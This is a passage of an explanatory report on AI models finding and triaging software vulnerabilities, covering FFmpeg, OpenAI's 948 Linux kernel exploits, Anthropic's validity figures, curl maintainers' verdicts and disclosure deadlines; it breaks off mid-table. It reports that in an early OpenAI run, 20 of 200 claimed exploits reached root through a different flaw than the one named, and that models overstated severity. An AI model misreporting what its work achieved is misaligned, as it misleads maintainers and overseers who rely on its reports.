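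Some of the flaws that testing missed were simple. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a flaw in how FFmpeg opens DHAV files, a format that security cameras use. FFmpeg reads four bytes at a position that apparently comes from the file itself, without checking that the position lies inside the memory block. Static analysis and fuzzing are good at catching this sort of mistake, but perhaps nobody had spent much effort on such an obscure format. A model can read neglected source files as carefully as popular ones.

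Models can also improve the older methods. OpenAI reported in June that engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a fuzzing operation with dozens of entry points in less than a day, work they estimated would normally take at least several weeks. They also had the model write code to feed the same inputs to several programs that implement the same protocol. Where two programs respond differently, one of them may have a bug, even if neither crashes. Another of their systems uses old CVE entries to search for similar mistakes elsewhere.

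The model's guesses are only as trustworthy as the test used to check them. For memory errors the test is excellent, because AddressSanitizer either reports a bad access or it does not. Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic's researchers sent it from a search of Firefox with Opus 4.6, and Carlini and colleagues found no false positives in FFmpeg. The researchers chose memory errors partly because they are easy to check.

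Logic errors have no such alarm. Finding one requires deciding what the program should do, and a model can get that wrong even when it runs the program correctly. OpenAI, whose Patch the Planet engineers look for many kinds of flaw, wrote that models produce "a high volume of false positives". This matters for a project like curl, where most vulnerabilities are not C mistakes.

### From one kernel flaw to 948

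In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tried OpenAI's model o3 on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan stresses in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that o3 had no tools, so it could read the code but not run it. Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that o3 found a flaw Heelan already knew about in 8 of 100 runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it also described a flaw he had not known about, in which one thread could release an object when a user logged off while another thread was still using it.

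When a model succeeds only 8 per cent of the time, a person has to sort through many wrong answers. By early 2026 the models could test their own guesses. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had found several kernel flaws open to remote attack with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run programs. "I have never found one of these in my life before," Carlini told a security conference. In June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had flagged hundreds of problems in the kernel and produced 24 working local privilege escalations.

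OpenAI's next attempt, in mid-October 2026, used an unreleased model on the latest kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 local privilege escalation flaws, each with a proposed patch. The run had a series of stages, each of which discarded some candidate flaws.

A first group of agents, copies of the model that work on their own, chose what to read. They looked for security-relevant code that an ordinary user's program can reach, and picked 5,034 targets. These came to about 2.8 million of the kernel's 40 million lines, according to iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root*. This step saves money, but the run did not examine the other 93 per cent. Some of that code may matter to other attackers, such as someone who can plug a device into the machine.

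A second group read the chosen code and returned 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, about one for every 1,200 lines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying these were too many for its researchers to sort by hand.

The next group therefore tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash without harming anything. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, or 74.7 per cent. This step filters out false alarms, such as cases where a check elsewhere in the code makes the dangerous situation impossible.

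Reports disagree about the other 584. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls them false positives. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that wrong analysis accounted for 3 per cent of the remaining findings. That would be about 17 of the 584, or about 70 if the 3 per cent refers to all the candidates. Either way, most of the 584 were probably real or at least undecided. Some kernel bugs appear only on particular hardware, or when two events happen within a tiny fraction of a second of each other. A virtual machine may never produce those conditions, so the check probably rejected some real flaws.

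A bug that can be reproduced is not always useful to an attacker. According to Punto Informatico, the agents judged that 1,238 of the reproduced flaws could give a user full control and that 313 could leak information. The other 173 were presumably less useful, such as plain crashes. Another group of agents then tried to write exploits that worked on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections switched on. They succeeded for 1,169 of the full-control flaws and 291 of the information leaks. The standard protections or the agents' own limits therefore prevented an exploit for only about 6 per cent of the flaws judged usable.

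A working exploit may not prove that the intended flaw is exploitable, because it may use another one. In an early run, agents claimed 200 successes, but people who examined them found that 20 had gained full control through a different, unknown flaw. This probably happened because the agents' goal was full control, and in a kernel with so many flaws there was often an easier way to get it.

Those 20 exploits proved that something was wrong with the kernel, but nothing about the flaws named in the reports. A maintainer might have fixed the named flaw and found that the exploit still worked, or rushed to fix a harmless bug while the dangerous one went unreported. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses its assigned flaw. One fairly simple way to check this is to fix only that flaw and see whether the exploit stops working.

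The last step reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws. Different agents often exploit the same mistake in different ways, so OpenAI grouped the exploits and counted one flaw for each patch it developed. The total therefore depends a little on how the fixes are divided into patches, since one patch can fix two separate mistakes or only part of one. Other people had already found some of the 948.

OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. In a sample of 166 exploits, the researchers found ten techniques that neither they nor the outside kernel specialists they consulted had seen before, which suggests the agents were doing more than repeating published methods.

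### What a flaw costs to find

The October run cost $1,213,430 in model usage fees, or $1,279 per flaw, including the exploit and draft patch. A July run with the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $3,094 per flaw.

| Search | Model | Fees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Claude Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | The 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg | Claude Mythos Preview | About $10,000 | The 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones |
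| Linux, ordinary desktop version | OpenAI's unreleased model | $1,213,430 | 948 privilege escalations |
| Linux, hardened version | OpenAI's unreleased model | $32,936 | 21 privilege escalations and 25 information leaks |

The security firm depthfirst reported 21 FFmpeg flaws for about $1,000, or less than $50 each. At the high end, a kernel flaw with a tested method of taking over the machine costs $1,279. These costs are hard to compare because a flaw that crashes a video player and one that gives an attacker control of a server each count as one flaw. Later searchers also have better models and can read about earlier findings.

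The fair price of finding a flaw is the total cost of all the runs divided by the number of useful findings. For OpenBSD, that is probably several hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but Anthropic had made a thousand runs and could not have known beforehand which would succeed.

Scanning code with a model can be very cheap. *System Over Model*, from AISLE, a firm that sells AI security tools, describes scanning a thousand-file project in ten minutes from a laptop with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Vidoc Security spent under $30 per file with much larger models. Cheap scanning helps only if a good filter then checks the model's guesses, and the filtering can take longer than the scan. In OpenAI's kernel run, finding candidate flaws took 12 hours and reproducing them took 30. Pesoli and colleagues had expected the work to shift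 from generating candidates to validating them.

OpenAI calls its figure of $1,279 per flaw an upper bound. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) explains that the company expects better tools to make the process cheaper. That is reasonable for the model fees, but the figure leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and those who review its results. The full cost of finding a flaw is therefore higher, by an amount nobody outside OpenAI knows.

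The company also compares its bill with the prizes that hacking contests have paid for a Linux privilege escalation: $20,000 at Pwn2Own and $70,000 at TyphoonPWN. At those prices the 948 flaws would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. This valuation is not very meaningful, because the contests paid so much only when such exploits were scarce, and no contest would buy 948 of them at the old price.

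The run on the hardened kernel is a fairer comparison. Its target was adapted from the one in kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for kernel exploits, and exposes less code to ordinary users than a desktop system does. The agents produced 21 privilege escalations in 112 hours, at about $1,570 each. Google's programme has accepted 26 exploits based on previously unknown flaws from all researchers in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its 21 would have earned about $1.5 million if Google had accepted them, around 45 times what they cost in fees.

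## Telling serious vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs

OpenAI counted a kernel flaw only after its agents had built a working exploit for it. Most scans just produce a list of suspected flaws, which can include both a way to take over a server and a crash that no attacker could cause. Somebody has to sort the list before maintainers can decide what to fix.

### What a reviewer asks

A reviewer first runs the report's test program on the current version of the software to see whether the flaw reproduces. Models have made this easier because they usually supply the program. Help Net Security quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as saying that a working exploit makes a report "basically job done for an engineer". Without an exploit, somebody has to check the report's reasoning by hand, and that reasoning can be badly wrong. One report that curl received in November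 had the correct behaviour backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

The reviewer also has to check whether the flaw is new, because someone else may have reported or fixed it while the finding waited in a queue.

Telling whether an attacker can reach the flaw is often harder. An overflow in code that reads only the administrator's own settings is of little use to an attacker, because anyone who can change those settings already controls the program. Many projects therefore publish a threat model, which lists the inputs and people their software trusts. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, treats data from the network as untrusted but trusts the operating system and the developer's own code, according to *not a security issue* (2026). Django, a toolkit for building websites, gives code examples of reports that its maintainers will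 reject. In most of these examples, the code passes unchecked input straight to an internal function, and the report attributes the flaw to that function.

Precise rules about what counts as a vulnerability help more than broad ones. If a project states that endless transfers do not count, because applications already have to handle stalled connections, a scanning tool can check a finding against that rule. A general statement that denial of service is out of scope leaves too much to interpretation.

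Severity also depends on how people use the software. The Apache Software Foundation ranks findings by how people deploy each program, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, so a flaw with a high severity rating moves down the list if it is in code that nobody reaches.

### Anthropic's 94 per cent

By 2 November 2026 Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates in open-source code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 6,009 to be valid:

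true positive rate = findings judged valid / findings reviewed = 6,009 / 6,376 = 94.2%

Anthropic's figure is what statisticians would call precision, so it doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. Statisticians normally use "true positive rate" for the share of all existing flaws that a search catches.

Anthropic also uses "valid" broadly. It includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, either because they fall outside the project's threat model or because normal use hardly ever reaches the code. It does this because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers have seen the reports, so nobody yet knows which findings the maintainers will accept. A finding can therefore count as a true positive when it is neither new nor within an attacker's reach. Anthropic describes the rate as only one proxy for impact and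 considers the number of patches, which is far smaller, more reliable.

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity finds it suspicious that the true-positive rate rose from 90.8 per cent in May to 94.2 per cent in November while Anthropic was withdrawing findings and marking many others as duplicates. These facts are mostly compatible, because the definition still counts a duplicate of a real bug as real. Garrity's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the label, since most readers would take a "true positive" to mean a new vulnerability that somebody ought to fix.

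The reviewed findings are not a random sample either, because the firms look at serious findings first. In May the model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates, or 27 per cent, as high or critical. By then the firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and Anthropic counted 1,752 reviewed findings rated high or critical. The two totals do not match exactly because Anthropic had checked a few of the 1,752 itself, but more than nine in ten reviewed findings must have been rated high or critical. There is no good reason to assume that 94 per cent of the unreviewed candidates are valid too, since the model may well be less reliable on the minor flaws that make up most of them.

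### Inflated severity

According to Anthropic's May figures, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be valid, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical. The other 493 valid findings were less serious than the model had rated them, and they outnumbered the 165 invalid findings by about three to one.

Maintainers lowered the severity ratings further. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among findings in Anthropic's public ledger rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the subject, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger.

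The real gap is probably wider. Maintainers usually rate a finding by publishing a security advisory, which they do not do for findings they consider ordinary bugs. The comparison therefore leaves out the cases where they disagreed most with the model.

Garrity suspects that Claude's severity ratings are generic because no specialist has written careful instructions for it. This is plausible but hard to check, because the ledger doesn't list the CVSS metric values behind each rating. Claude can identify an out-of-bounds write from the code, but the code alone may not show that few users enable the affected feature.

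### Curl's verdicts

Curl's maintainers have publicly judged two batches of Anthropic's findings. In May someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the project's code for them and sent a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, reports that the security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one as a vulnerability. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The second batch was the 45 claims that OSS Scanner emailed in November. That count excludes 23 findings in the same email that Anthropic had itself labelled ordinary bugs.

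| Maintainers' verdict | May scan | November batch |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or simply wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

The maintainers confirmed 11 per cent of the November claims. Anthropic had rated only one of them medium, and the maintainers downgraded it to low. Four in five of the claims were "just a bug", compared with an average of 43 per cent in the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in 2026. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Many described combinations of options that no real application would use, and no user had ever run into the problems.

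Each CVE that curl publishes makes security teams around the world check and update their copies, which is a lot of work for people outside the project. Stenberg therefore tries not to issue a CVE for a flaw that would never hurt anyone. The maintainers call such a flaw "lower than LOW".

In December 2025, for example, curl's maintainers fixed a bug in how it checked security certificates but refused to issue a CVE. When a web address began with a dot, as in https://.example.com/, curl could accept a certificate that it should have refused. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attacker would normally need enough access to the victim's machine to add the name there by hand. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and agreed with them in June 2026.

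The curl maintainers have an incentive to classify reports as ordinary bugs, because they are overloaded and must write an advisory for every vulnerability they confirm. They had also recently raised the standard for a LOW rating, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have received a CVE a year earlier. However, they discussed all 45 claims in curl's public issue tracker, where anyone could object.

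### Why 94 and 11 per cent can both be right

Of curl's 45 November findings, 41 described real problems, but the maintainers considered only five of those to be security problems, a true positive rate of 11 per cent. A hired reviewer who followed Anthropic's definition could have counted all 41, a rate of 91 per cent. That is the maximum under the definition, since a strict reviewer might have rejected some of the 36 bugs that the maintainers did not consider security problems.

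That explains most of the difference, and the choice of findings probably explains some of the rest. The firms mainly review findings that the model considers serious, whereas Anthropic had rated 44 of curl's 45 as low severity. Testers had rejected only one of 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner across 48 projects. Flaws are also harder to find in curl than in most projects. Before the May scan, other AI tools had led its developers to merge between two and three hundred bug fixes in less than a year, so the easier flaws were gone.

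The choice of reviewer may also matter. Anthropic engages the firms, which gives them a reason to overstate severity, while maintainers must spend their own time on each confirmed flaw, which gives them a reason to understate it. Anthropic admits that OSS Scanner can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. According to Stenberg, people who report vulnerabilities are also bad at telling them from ordinary bugs.

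Curl's maintainers had to read nine reports for each vulnerability they confirmed, which is a lot for a team of seven. Eight of every nine reports pointed to something that needed repair, so the work was useful. But it may not have been the best use of their time, since they probably wouldn't have looked for most of these bugs themselves.

### One serious flaw in curl

Percentages give every finding equal weight, which can be misleading, as curl's October flaw, CVE-2026-92392, shows. Luna Tong at Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner before the service opened to the public, and reported it on 15 September. Curl's security team confirmed it within hours and rated it HIGH, which it had done only twice since 2021. The maintainers shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out.

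They stopped short of rating it CRITICAL because an attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must match the victim's memory layout and fit the attacking data into about 23 bytes, and also needs a valid certificate for the malicious server and an upload of about 135 kilobytes. However, curl sends the server some of its own memory addresses during the attack, which helps the attacker get past one of the main defences in modern operating systems.

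The May scan had missed this flaw, although the faulty code was already in curl and the scan covered curl's handling of HTTP/2, the protocol involved. Its report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in May that he saw no evidence that Mythos found better flaws than earlier tools, and that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. That was a reasonable conclusion from one low-severity flaw, but a single report four months later made it look premature. The maintainers do not know which model OSS Scanner uses, so the improvement may come from a stronger model, a better method or luck.

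Anthropic made 51 claims about curl in these three reports, and the maintainers confirmed seven. The October flaw probably mattered more to curl's users than the other six together. A project that had stopped reading the reports after the May scan would have missed it.

### The 481 kernel CVEs of July

The Linux kernel project issues CVE numbers far more freely than curl does and leaves the triage to its users. In July 2026, someone complained on a public security mailing list that the number of entries made it impossible to judge each change. Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux distribution supplier CIQ, replied with a triage of all 481 kernel CVEs published since the start of that month.

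Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, explains that several Claude models did the sorting. The cheaper ones dismissed the easy cases, and the more expensive ones studied the rest.

| Stage | What the models did | CVEs left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 481 |
| 1 | Read the published descriptions | 267 |
| 2 | Read the code of each fix | 63 |
| 3 | Studied in depth whether an attacker could use the flaw | 27 |
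| 4 | Tried to refute each remaining finding and ranked the rest | 9 |

None of the 481 bugs called for emergency patching across the industry. The nine that were not dismissed, about 2 per cent, were dangerous only in particular set-ups. One lets a malicious virtual machine break out and take over its host, but only on certain AMD processors with a memory-encryption feature. Another allows an attack from the local network on machines that use a particular Intel network card from around 2009 in an unusual mode. A cloud company that rents out the AMD machines should treat the first as urgent, while most other users can wait for their normal updates. The rest were typically dismissed because they needed rare hardware, a debugging option, or administrator rights that would make an attack pointless.

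The triage cost about $192 in model fees, or 40 cents per CVE. Alsawaf warns against trusting a single pass. Later checks corrected the reasoning on one flaw and found that the models had wrongly rated two others as usable for privilege escalation.

Those checks caught flaws whose severity had been overstated. Understated severity is harder to notice, because the pipeline dropped 214 CVEs based on little more than their descriptions. Some of its reasons are also weak. It dismissed one flaw in the kernel's virtual-machine code as a "real host use-after-free with escalation potential, but already fixed upstream". Kernel CVEs are normally issued after the fix, so that reason could dismiss almost all of them, and an upstream fix does not protect a machine that hasn't installed it.

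The models also judged most flaws by reading code instead of trying to exploit them. Three months later, OpenAI's agents exploited nearly every kernel flaw that they judged could give a user full control. The agents had searched for that kind of flaw, so their results do not contradict Alsawaf's, but they suggest that a determined attacker can do more with a flaw than a cautious reading of the code implies. The triage is good evidence that most kernel CVEs are not urgent, but weaker evidence that all 472 dismissed ones are harmless.

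### Bug reports in 101 projects

Curl and the kernel are both unusual, so a wider sample is useful. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 public bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026. The reports come from the Linux kernel and 100 other projects, drawn at random from the most popular projects in eight programming languages on the code-hosting site GitHub, after keeping only those with moderate numbers of reports. One language model labelled each report and the maintainers' response, a second repeated the labelling, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements.

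The study covers all kinds of bugs but does not include private security reports. It also counts AI involvement only when the discussion reveals it, so it places reporters with undisclosed AI use in the group with no known AI involvement.

| AI's part in the report | Reports | Confirmed | Undecided | Confirmed, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the bug | 396 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
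| AI helped a person report a bug | 2,508 | 32.5% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Maintainers suspected AI | 96 | 22.9% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| No known AI | 117,918 | 29.2% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

Liu and colleagues found almost no overall difference between AI and other reports when they compared reports within the same project and the same three months. The last column seems to favour AI, but most AI reports are recent and nearly half went to projects written in Python.

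The confirmation rate for reports of AI-found bugs was about 11 percentage points lower than for comparable reports, mainly because maintainers never reached a verdict on so many of the AI-found bugs. Fewer than one in five of the AI-found bug reports got a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Liu and colleagues think that maintainers see little reason to investigate a problem that no user has run into, and Stenberg's description of the November batch fits that explanation.

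AI reports are getting better. Among those that maintainers decided, the share confirmed rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter, after controlling for the project and the role AI played. Over the same period, the share of AI reports left undecided grew from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. If maintainers settle the clearest reports first, and the unclear ones are more often wrong, some of the measured improvement comes from leaving the unclear ones undecided. Curl's experience suggests that much of the improvement is real. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

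The odds that maintainers would confirm a bug were 2.25 times as high when reporters used AI to reproduce it, but hardly changed when they used AI to write the report. The test programs still need checking. Maintainers rejected 24 per cent of those that AI had clearly written and 5 per cent of the others, although the first figure is based on only 34 programs.

Liu and colleagues then followed their own advice. They used AI with fuzzing to find bugs, reran every test on the latest version, had colleagues look for misuse of the software, and put a named person in charge of answering questions. Of the 53 reports they submitted, maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. The confirmed reports made up 95 per cent of those decided.

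## Private reports and deadlines when many people find the same flaw

Anyone who confirms a serious flaw in shared code must decide whom to tell first. Publishing it warns users but also alerts attackers before a fix exists. Telling only the maintainers keeps the report from attackers, but users stay exposed without knowing it.

Long before AI models could find flaws, security researchers argued over whether to report them privately. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) described "responsible disclosure", which meant telling the vendor privately and publishing the details when a fix was out or later, and "full disclosure", which meant giving everybody the details. Private reporting, now usually called coordinated disclosure, became normal practice.

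Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until an attacker finds it too. After that, secrecy mostly helps the attacker, because users who could have switched off the affected feature don't know that they should. How long a finder should keep quiet therefore depends on how quickly the maintainers can fix the flaw and how soon someone else is likely to find it.

### Ninety days

Finders set deadlines because a vendor under no pressure may leave a flaw unfixed for years. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. From 2021 until November 2026, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and withheld the details for 30 days after a fix so that users could install it. It could add 14 days if a fix was nearly ready. Google Project Zero (2019) justified this extension with the example of a vendor whose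 monthly update was due two days after the deadline.

Anthropic also began with a 90-day deadline and waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to repair. This is easier on maintainers, but it puts less pressure on a vendor that ignores reports. OpenAI keeps the right to publish if it thinks the public interest requires it.

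Several of Anthropic's rules especially help small projects. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms a finding before the company reports it. Anthropic labels reports that came from AI, offers a candidate patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace before sending a project a large batch. If maintainers disagree with its severity rating, it usually accepts theirs. When attackers are already using a flaw, it aims to publish after only seven days.

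### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Anthropic has announced thousands of flaws that it cannot yet describe publicly, which makes its claims hard to check. It therefore keeps a public ledger of hash commitments. For each finding, Anthropic writes a document in a fixed format that gives the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a hash function that turns text of any length into a 512-bit string. Recovering the text from the string is impractical, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different string. Anthropic publishes the string first and the document when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then hash the document and check whether the strings match.

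A match proves that Anthropic already had those details when the string appeared, so the company cannot read about someone else's discovery and claim it afterwards. The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the string first appeared in the ledger. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck says the company updates the ledger only in occasional large batches. The ledger might not settle who found a flaw first if Anthropic and another finder claimed dates only a few weeks apart.

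The ledger also gives users little warning. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, an entry is only a string and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings, but it names the project only when the window closes. Until then, a company that builds FFmpeg into its products cannot tell from the ledger that a serious FFmpeg flaw is awaiting a fix.

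Google took nearly the opposite approach in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero began to publish the vendor or project, the affected product, the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the rule as a trial, explained that fixes often got stuck between the original vendor and companies downstream. A phone maker that knows a flaw exists in its chip supplier's driver can ask for the fix and prepare to ship it. Project Zero also has a public table for the first date on which it knows a user's device received the fix.

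Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, since a name and a date don't reveal how the flaw works. That was reasonable in 2025, but it is a weaker argument now that a model can search a small project for a few dollars, because attackers can use the notices to pick projects where a search is likely to succeed. The notices make little difference for FFmpeg, since everyone already assumes that it has undiscovered flaws. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the rule because Google is not a neutral party and competes with some of the companies whose flaws it announces.

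### The dispute over a 1995 game

Google's trial also covered Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero and Google DeepMind built to find vulnerabilities. In 2025 Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format from the game company LucasArts. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's developers patched it, but in late October they publicly called the report "CVE slop" and asked whether it was fair for "trillion-dollar corporations" to search hobby code with AI and expect volunteers to fix it.

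On the technical question, Google had the better case. The flaw could put more people at risk than the old game's players, because FFmpeg chooses a decoder to suit the file, and an attacker can supply the file. A website that converts its users' videos with a full copy of FFmpeg could run the Smush decoder on a newly made file. Chrome probably could not, because it compiles in only a few formats.

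The volunteers objected that Google's deadline applies whether or not a patch is available. A company can move engineers onto an urgent flaw, but a volunteer project may have nobody free. Stenberg says open-source projects usually have no legal duty to fix anything, but that curl would damage its reputation if it stopped fixing flaws, and some of its developers also sell support. A public notice with a date adds to that pressure. Willis, for Google, defended applying one rule to everyone, and users are in the same danger whether volunteers or employees maintain the code.

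FFmpeg had a stronger argument about money. Google uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, so it benefits from the repair and can easily afford it. Google contributed something by finding the flaw, since a professional audit is expensive. But as AI makes finding flaws cheaper, the repair becomes a larger share of the work, and Google had left it to volunteers. The developers mainly demanded that companies send fixes with their reports. Somebody who knows the decoder still has to review an outsider's patch, but checking a good patch usually takes less time than writing one.

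Since then, the companies that find flaws have taken on more of the repair work. OpenAI's Patch the Planet engineers write patches for the flaws they find, and Anthropic includes candidate patches with many reports. This change may have had little to do with the dispute, because models had also become much better at writing patches.

FFmpeg's developers got no concessions on deadlines, and Google has since made its deadlines stricter. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero defends the change by saying that volunteer projects fixed every bug the team reported in 2026 in under 30 days, except for one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can deal quickly with a few serious, well-documented reports, but weaker evidence about projects that receive dozens at once.

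### How often two people find the same flaw

The usual estimates of rediscovery come from two studies published in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities recorded in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and concluded that at least two parties independently find 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities within a year.

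If rediscovery happened at a constant rate, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within T days would be

1 − (1 − r)^(T/365),

where r is the yearly rate. At RAND's rate, 90 days of secrecy carries a risk of about 1.4 per cent, and at Herr's rates about 4 to 5 per cent. Giving a vendor three months therefore looked fairly safe. But Herr's team also found that 20 per cent of Android flaws had a second finder within only 90 days, so the rate is not constant. Rediscoveries probably bunch together because many people search the same code with the same methods at the same time.

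AI scanning makes it much more common for several people to find the same flaw. The Linux kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week two years ago and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most were sound, but many were duplicates. Kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau told Torvalds in *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026) that he saw up to three reports of the same bug within two days. Anthropic and Project Zero both cited rediscovery when they changed their deadlines in November, but neither said how often it happens.

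In Anthropic's ledger, the label "duplicate" marks a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. By 2 November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries (22.5 per cent) carried the label, up from two in early September. Garrity took this to mean that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic explained in November that it had just marked many of its own repeats.

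The 22.5 per cent therefore measures how often Anthropic found the same flaw more than once. This still has some bearing on secrecy, because if separate runs of a model keep finding the same flaw, an outsider with a similar model will probably find it too. But some of the repeats may be different crashes with a single cause, which Anthropic counted separately until someone noticed the connection.

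Anthropic records outsiders' finds in other places. It marks an entry "withdrawn" if the finding repeats a known issue, but also if it retracts the finding or edits the details. Garrity counted 419 withdrawn entries, 5.7 per cent of the ledger, only some of which are outside finds. Other outside finds get a separate "duplicate" verdict on their individual pages. No published total combines the withdrawn and duplicate findings.

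Other people do find flaws before Anthropic reports them. VulnCheck lists several that were patched before Anthropic's report, and an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's delays make this more likely. The 90-day deadline starts when maintainers receive the report, but the risk of rediscovery starts earlier, when the model finds the flaw. VulnCheck warned in September that unreported findings would become outdated as other people found them, and most of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates are still waiting for review.

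OpenAI's October search of the kernel produced a larger figure that is just as hard to interpret. By the end of ten days of scanning and manual analysis, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, another 43 had patches waiting in a staging area, and 299 were under public discussion. These 403 flaws are 42.5 per cent of the total. TechRadar presents the patched and staged flaws as evidence that not all 948 were new.

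Some of the 403 were independent finds, since OpenAI thanked the wider security community for contributing its own finds. But OpenAI has also sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches. Help Net Security does not say how many it sent during the ten days, so some of the 299 public discussions may have begun with OpenAI's reports. The number of independent finds could be anywhere from a handful to 403. The 61 patched flaws are the most likely to be independent finds, because a flaw that OpenAI found during the run would have needed human review, a report and a maintainer's approval within ten days.

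Even if those 61 were the only independent finds, the overlap would be 6.4 per cent, more than RAND's estimate for a whole year. The comparison is imperfect because RAND's estimate covers the year after a discovery, while some of the 61 may have been known before OpenAI started. But a flaw that somebody else already knows about is no safer than one they find later.

In April 2026 the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley raised another possibility on a public security mailing list. If AI companies train their models on users' prompts, a maintainer who asks a model for help with a secret flaw may make that flaw easier for later users to find. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) reproduces Stanley's message, which proposes avoiding AI help with embargoed flaws. Stanley offered no evidence that this had happened and expected some delay before a model learned anything from the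 prompts. Independent rediscovery is a simpler explanation for the duplicates. People can also break an embargo, as an unidentified third party did with the kernel flaw Dirty Frag, according to The Record.

### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic both responded to rediscovery by shortening their deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* dates Google's announcement to 13 November 2026. Anthropic followed three days later.

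| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
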